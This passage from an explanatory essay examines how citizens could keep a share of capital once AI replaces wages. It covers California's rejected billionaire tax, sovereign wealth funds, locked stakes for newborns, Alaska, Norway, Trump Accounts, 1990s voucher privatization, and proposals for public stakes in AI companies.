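That is a small response, but the people who left may have been unusually rich, and extending the estimate to a 10% tax would be guesswork. Many wealthy Scandinavians also ran businesses that depended on local workers and customers. Owners who only held shares in automated companies would have less to keep them at home, though their friends, families and favorite places would still be there.

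### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang 2026, *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax*). It would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, mostly to pay for healthcare. The union behind it expected to raise $100 billion, which implies that the state's billionaires own about $2 trillion.

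Billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the tax, and opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. The $378 million was about 0.4% of what the billionaires would have paid in tax, so it was well worth spending if it changed the result. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, also opposed the tax, and critics warned that billionaires would leave and take their future income tax payments with them. In June the union had offered to cut the rate to 2% but could not reach a deal with Newsom's office.

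Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans California from taxing people's financial assets in future. Only another popular vote can undo the ban, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). In the same election, voters in three states supported taxes on high incomes. Washington kept a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners, and California extended its tax increase on incomes above $371,000.

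Those income taxes would apply to dividends in a post-labor economy, but largely not to its fastest-growing fortunes. If an AI founder's shares rise in value by $10 billion and the founder sells none of them, the gain is not taxable income.

The vote is limited evidence about how people would vote without wages. Most Californians had jobs or pensions, and the tax would have paid for public services rather than their own living expenses. Voters with no other income would have a much stronger reason to support such a tax, but its opponents would also have far more money to spend against it. The union says it plans to try again in 2028, when any new tax on financial assets would also have to overturn Proposition 42.

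## Giving citizens a share of the capital

People who spend all the tax revenue they receive still own no capital. Several proposals would therefore give citizens some of the capital or have the state hold it for them. Trammell and Ho rank the options by how much control over capital each would give ordinary people.

Private philanthropy gives citizens the least influence, because they would get only what owners chose to give. A universal basic income pays everyone cash, but citizens can influence companies only by electing politicians who tax and regulate them. A sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund, gives citizens a little more influence because the state can vote as a shareholder. It also collects dividends even if a company moves abroad. Under universal basic capital, every citizen owns income-producing assets, such as shares in an index fund, and can vote them without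 going through the state. Trammell and Ho also imagine giving each citizen a switch that shuts down some of the machines, so that people without jobs could still do something like go on strike.

The ranking is approximate, because a fund that votes a large block of shares might give citizens more say than individual accounts holding non-voting stock.

### Cash or shares

The case for cash is that people can choose. They could use a basic income to buy shares, bonds or a family farm, or spend it all and rely on the next payment.

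Trammell and Ho give three reasons why a government might hand out assets anyway. People who are used to earning a living might save too little or invest badly. Concentrated ownership could harm everyone, for instance if the richest owners used fleets of drones to gain political power. And a large fund can invest more cheaply than millions of small savers, especially in private companies.

Concentrated ownership is the strongest of these reasons, because leaving the choice to each family doesn't prevent it. A family that spends its payment instead of buying $10,000 of shares has almost no effect on who controls the economy, so each family can reasonably spend the money even if everyone investing would make them all safer.

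### The options after one, three and five generations

Suppose a small group owns all the capital when wages end. Capital earns 10% a year, and owners reinvest 60% of that. Each year the government takes 1% of the group's capital and uses it for everyone else. With generations of 30 years, the other citizens would own the following share of all capital, either directly or through the state:

| Use of the money | 30 years | 90 years | 150 years |
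|---|---|---|---|
| Cash, which people spend | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sovereign wealth fund | 26% | 59% | 78% |
| Shares that nobody may sell | 26% | 59% | 78% |
| Shares, of which people sell and spend an extra 7% a year | 12% | 14% | 14% |

The fund and the locked shares also reinvest 60% of their returns and pay out the rest. In the last row, people sell their shares about as fast as ordinary Swedish heirs used up their inheritances, and the original owners buy back most of those shares.

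The fund pays citizens less than the cash program would for the first 22 years, although after 90 years it pays nearly six times as much. People without wages can't wait 22 years, so a fund needs to start while most people still have jobs. Korinek and Lockwood likewise list sovereign wealth funds and universal basic capital among the measures to take before labor loses its importance.

### A stake for every newborn

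Now suppose that every member of one generation receives an equal stake at birth and that these stakes are all the capital there is. A random half of each generation sells and spends everything it is free to sell. The others keep their capital and leave it to one child each. The richest tenth would then own:

| Rule | After 1 generation | After 3 | After 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stake, free to sell | 20% | 80% | 100% |
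| One stake, free to sell, plus a grant to every later newborn from a 25% estate tax | 18% | 46% | 52% |
| One stake, half of it locked | 13% | 18% | 13% |
| One stake, all of it locked | 10% | 10% | 10% |

With a single unrestricted stake, one family line in 32 owns all the capital after five generations. A child whose parent sold starts with nothing and has no wages to buy back in. If the same half of families sold in every generation, the top share would stay at 20%, because the other half would never sell.

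Repeated grants stop concentration at 52%, and every child starts with at least a quarter of the average. Locking half the stake works much better, because the locked halves last while people keep selling the unlocked halves. After five generations, 97% of the remaining capital is locked.

Even with locked stakes, repeated grants are needed if families differ in size. If four children split each stake equally, each descendant has 1/64 of the original after three generations. Locked stakes also lose half their value relative to unrestricted fortunes about every 35 years if they pay out so much that they grow two percentage points a year more slowly.

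A ban on selling the shares has to cover borrowing too, or people could pledge their future dividends to a lender. Trammell and Ho suggest a similar restriction for basic income, since Americans already can't borrow against their Social Security. The drawback is that someone with a medical emergency can't sell their shares or borrow against them.

### Alaska and Norway

The Alaska Permanent Fund invests part of the state's oil revenue. In 2025 it held over $80 billion, or about $110,000 per resident. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, most recently $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Residents have equal claims on the fund regardless of age or wealth, and they lose their claims if they move away. They can't sell their claims or leave them to heirs, so this part of Alaskans' wealth can't become concentrated.

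Politicians can cut the payments, however. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for dividends, which reduced the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022. The state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature has to approve the dividend annually.

Norway's sovereign wealth fund held about $2 trillion in 2025, more than $350,000 per Norwegian, and owned about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government spends about 3% of the fund each year, roughly its expected return, through its budget. That is more than $10,000 per person, mostly as public services. Private wealth in Norway is still very unequal, so the fund equalizes what people receive more than what they personally own.

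Alaska's and Norway's funds are good evidence that a democracy can hold capital for its citizens for decades without spending it. They are weaker evidence about a post-labor economy, because most Alaskans and Norwegians live on pay and pensions. Voters who depended on the fund for food might push harder to spend it down, or they might defend it more strongly.

### Accounts for children

In July 2026 the United States launched investment accounts for children called Trump Accounts. The government contributes $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 through 2028. The Washington Times (2026) put the cost at roughly $3.6 billion a year. Families can contribute up to $5,000 a year. The law, as summarized in the Federal Register, allows funds that track the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American companies, but not funds that track a single industry.

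The money is locked until the child turns 18. The child then takes control and can withdraw it or keep it invested under the rules for retirement accounts, according to the Senate Republican Leader's office.

The grants are equal, but the accounts will become unequal because some families will add more money. The Office of Rep. Taylor projects that an account with only the government's $1,000 could reach about $243,000 by age 55, while one that receives $5,000 every year could reach $13 million, about 53 times as much. Both projections assume returns of about 10.5% a year. If inflation is 3%, the $243,000 would buy what $48,000 buys today. Without wages, only families that already own capital could add $5,000 a year.

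Enrollment in Trump Accounts went much better once it became automatic. After the July launch, some parents waited weeks for the $1,000 (Balingit, 2026, *Trump Accounts draw 6.5 million sign-ups, but some families are still waiting*). By October there were nearly 70 million accounts, and the government had opened more than 60 million of them automatically (Lin, 2026, *Elon Musk vows a SpaceX share for 'all kids in America'*). Parents still have to claim an account before they can manage it.

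Private donors have promised more than the government has paid in. The computer magnate Michael Dell and his wife Susan pledged $250 for each of 25 million children. SpaceX and Elon Musk each pledged one share per active account, together worth about $255 a child in late November. Children generally can't sell donated shares for up to five years. Lin calculates that SpaceX's half of the gift dilutes existing shareholders by about 0.5% and leaves Musk with roughly 82% of the votes, so the children would gain some wealth but almost no control over the company.

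The sums are also tiny relative to what Americans own. The accounts held a little over $9 billion in late November, and the SpaceX gift could add nearly $18 billion. Together that is about 0.04% of the value of the shares American households own.

Baby bonds give larger grants to poorer children. Connecticut invests $3,200 for each baby whose birth its Medicaid program covers, and at 7% a year that would grow to about $11,000 by age 18. Recipients can use the money for education, a home, a business or retirement savings. This narrows the wealth gap at age 18, but some of these uses don't produce income, and education is a much worse investment when nobody hires.

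Britain gave most children born from September 2002 at least £250 to invest, then closed the scheme to new babies at the start of 2011. In 2024 about 670,000 young adults had yet to claim their accounts, which were worth about £2,200 on average.

### Vouchers in Prague and Moscow

The Czech and Russian governments ran the largest experiments in giving citizens shares when they privatized state companies in the 1990s. In 1992 Czech adults could buy a book of vouchers for about a week's pay and exchange them for shares. About six million people took part in the first round and placed nearly three-quarters of their vouchers with investment funds. The best-known fund group, Harvard Capital and Consulting, promised a tenfold return and had no connection with the university. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, moved much of the money abroad, a kind of looting Czechs called "tunneling", and a Czech court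 later convicted him of fraud in his absence.

Starting in October 1992, Russia gave about 144 million people one voucher each, which they could exchange for shares, hand to a fund or sell. Consumer prices rose about 25-fold that year, and many people sold immediately, often for $4 to $20. Managers and outside investors bought the vouchers in bulk. Russia's oligarchs also emerged through rigged auctions in 1995 and 1996, which didn't involve citizens' vouchers and gave a few bankers several of the most valuable oil and metals companies.

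Citizens of Russia and the Czech Republic started with nearly equal claims, and within a few years a small group controlled most of the large companies in each country. People without wages would be under even more pressure to sell than Russians were. But a share in a broad index fund has a public price, whereas nobody in 1992 knew what a Soviet factory was worth. A ban on selling would have helped in Russia, but it wouldn't have stopped Czech fund managers from stealing.

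### Public stakes in AI companies

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. The company has reportedly offered to donate 1–5% of its own shares (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, floated the idea of every leading AI company giving 5%, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026).

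President Trump said in June that the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes Anthropic as not taking part in the plan. The administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, but *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) found no legal mechanism for doing the same with AI companies. At an $850 billion valuation, 5% of OpenAI would be worth about $125 per American.

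Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed going much further, with a one-time 50% tax that the largest AI companies would pay in stock (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Fortune (2026) reports that the threshold is $200 million in annual sales. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and a 5% yearly dividend would pay everyone a little over $1,000. Fast-growing AI companies rarely pay out 5% of their value, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to pay the dividend. Paying everyone $30,000 a year at the same rate would require a fund about 29 times as large.

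A fund like this gives adults a share of the capital, which children's accounts don't. Cannon (2026), in *Innovation Accounts should do for the potential AI job wipeout*, instead proposes accounts that would give adults a stake in technology stocks.

None of these plans was close to taking effect in the fall of 2026. In October, *Silicon Valley Socialism* (Cameron, 2026) still described an AI wealth fund as an idea under discussion. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suspects that the companies want a public stake as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and weak profits.

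### Who votes the shares?

Critics of the Sanders bill object mainly to political control. The Washington Examiner's *Sanders AI plan would create seven-member commission with vast influence over economy* stresses how much power the seven members would have, all of them nominated by the president. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, adds that a government that owned half of these companies would have a reason never to let them fail. The government would also be regulating companies whose profits paid for its voters' checks.

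Wilkins and Tucker (2026) reply in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the civic benefits of public ownership. Norway offers a more cautious model. Its fund may hold at most 10% of the votes in any listed company, so it has little power to favor a company or block its decisions. In 2025 the fund voted against Musk's pay package at Tesla, but the package passed easily.

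Individual accounts would avoid the need for a single commission, but small shareholders seldom organize, and founders often keep special voting shares. To give citizens real influence, a government would have to change those voting rules as well as hand out stock.

### Investors' incentives

Sanders argues that the public deserves a share because AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge. Cameron objects that AI companies are very different from the industries behind Norway's and Alaska's funds. One difference is that oil was in the ground whether or not anyone invested, while investors had to pay to create the AI companies.

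A fund's effect on investment depends heavily on how it gets its shares. In the previous section's example, ten AI companies cost $10 billion each, and the only survivor was worth $100 billion. If the state takes half of the survivor, the investors lose $50 billion overall. If it had instead bought half of all ten at the start, paying $50 billion, it would have the same stake and the investors would have broken even. Korinek and Lockwood think funds and universal basic capital can spread AI's gains without the distortions of taxing ordinary returns. That holds for shares that a government buys or that companies donate, but much less for shares that a government seizes after a company has succeeded. A one-time seizure would do little harm to future investment only if investors believed it would never happen again.

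### People in other countries

An American fund would pay only Americans, although AI would replace workers everywhere. Any country can buy foreign shares, as Norway does, but most lack the oil wealth that pays for Norway's. A $1,000 stake for every Indian would cost about $1.45 trillion, more than a third of India's annual output. At a 5% payout, it would bring each person $50 a year. Buying early would help, because share prices rise as investors come to expect automation. For the poorest countries, a meaningful stake would probably have to be a gift from the countries or companies that own the machines.

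### Would a state without workers keep paying?

Trammell and Ho describe a common worry that if nobody needs workers, governments may stop paying a basic income, because people could no longer put pressure on them by striking. On this view, democracy and the welfare state flourished after the Industrial Revolution partly because elites needed educated workers, who could organize and strike.

They reply that rich countries already spend heavily on people whose labor is worth little, especially the elderly and the disabled. This is only somewhat reassuring, because today's taxpayers expect to grow old and could become disabled, so they are partly insuring themselves. Someone who owns a billion dollars of robots has much less reason to expect to need a basic income.

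Owning assets gives people some protection against government cuts. Alaska's governor could halve a dividend with a veto, but when Britain ended its grants for newborns, it left the existing accounts alone. However, in 2010 and 2011 Hungary pushed almost all of the three million people with private pension accounts to hand them over to the state, largely by threatening their state pensions. Legal title makes expropriation more conspicuous and therefore harder, but it depends on the same government that would otherwise send the checks.

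The argument for kill switches is that they can physically stop a machine without relying on a court. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the switches would carry immense risks if done badly. If one American in a million were willing to use a switch out of spite, that would be about 340 people.
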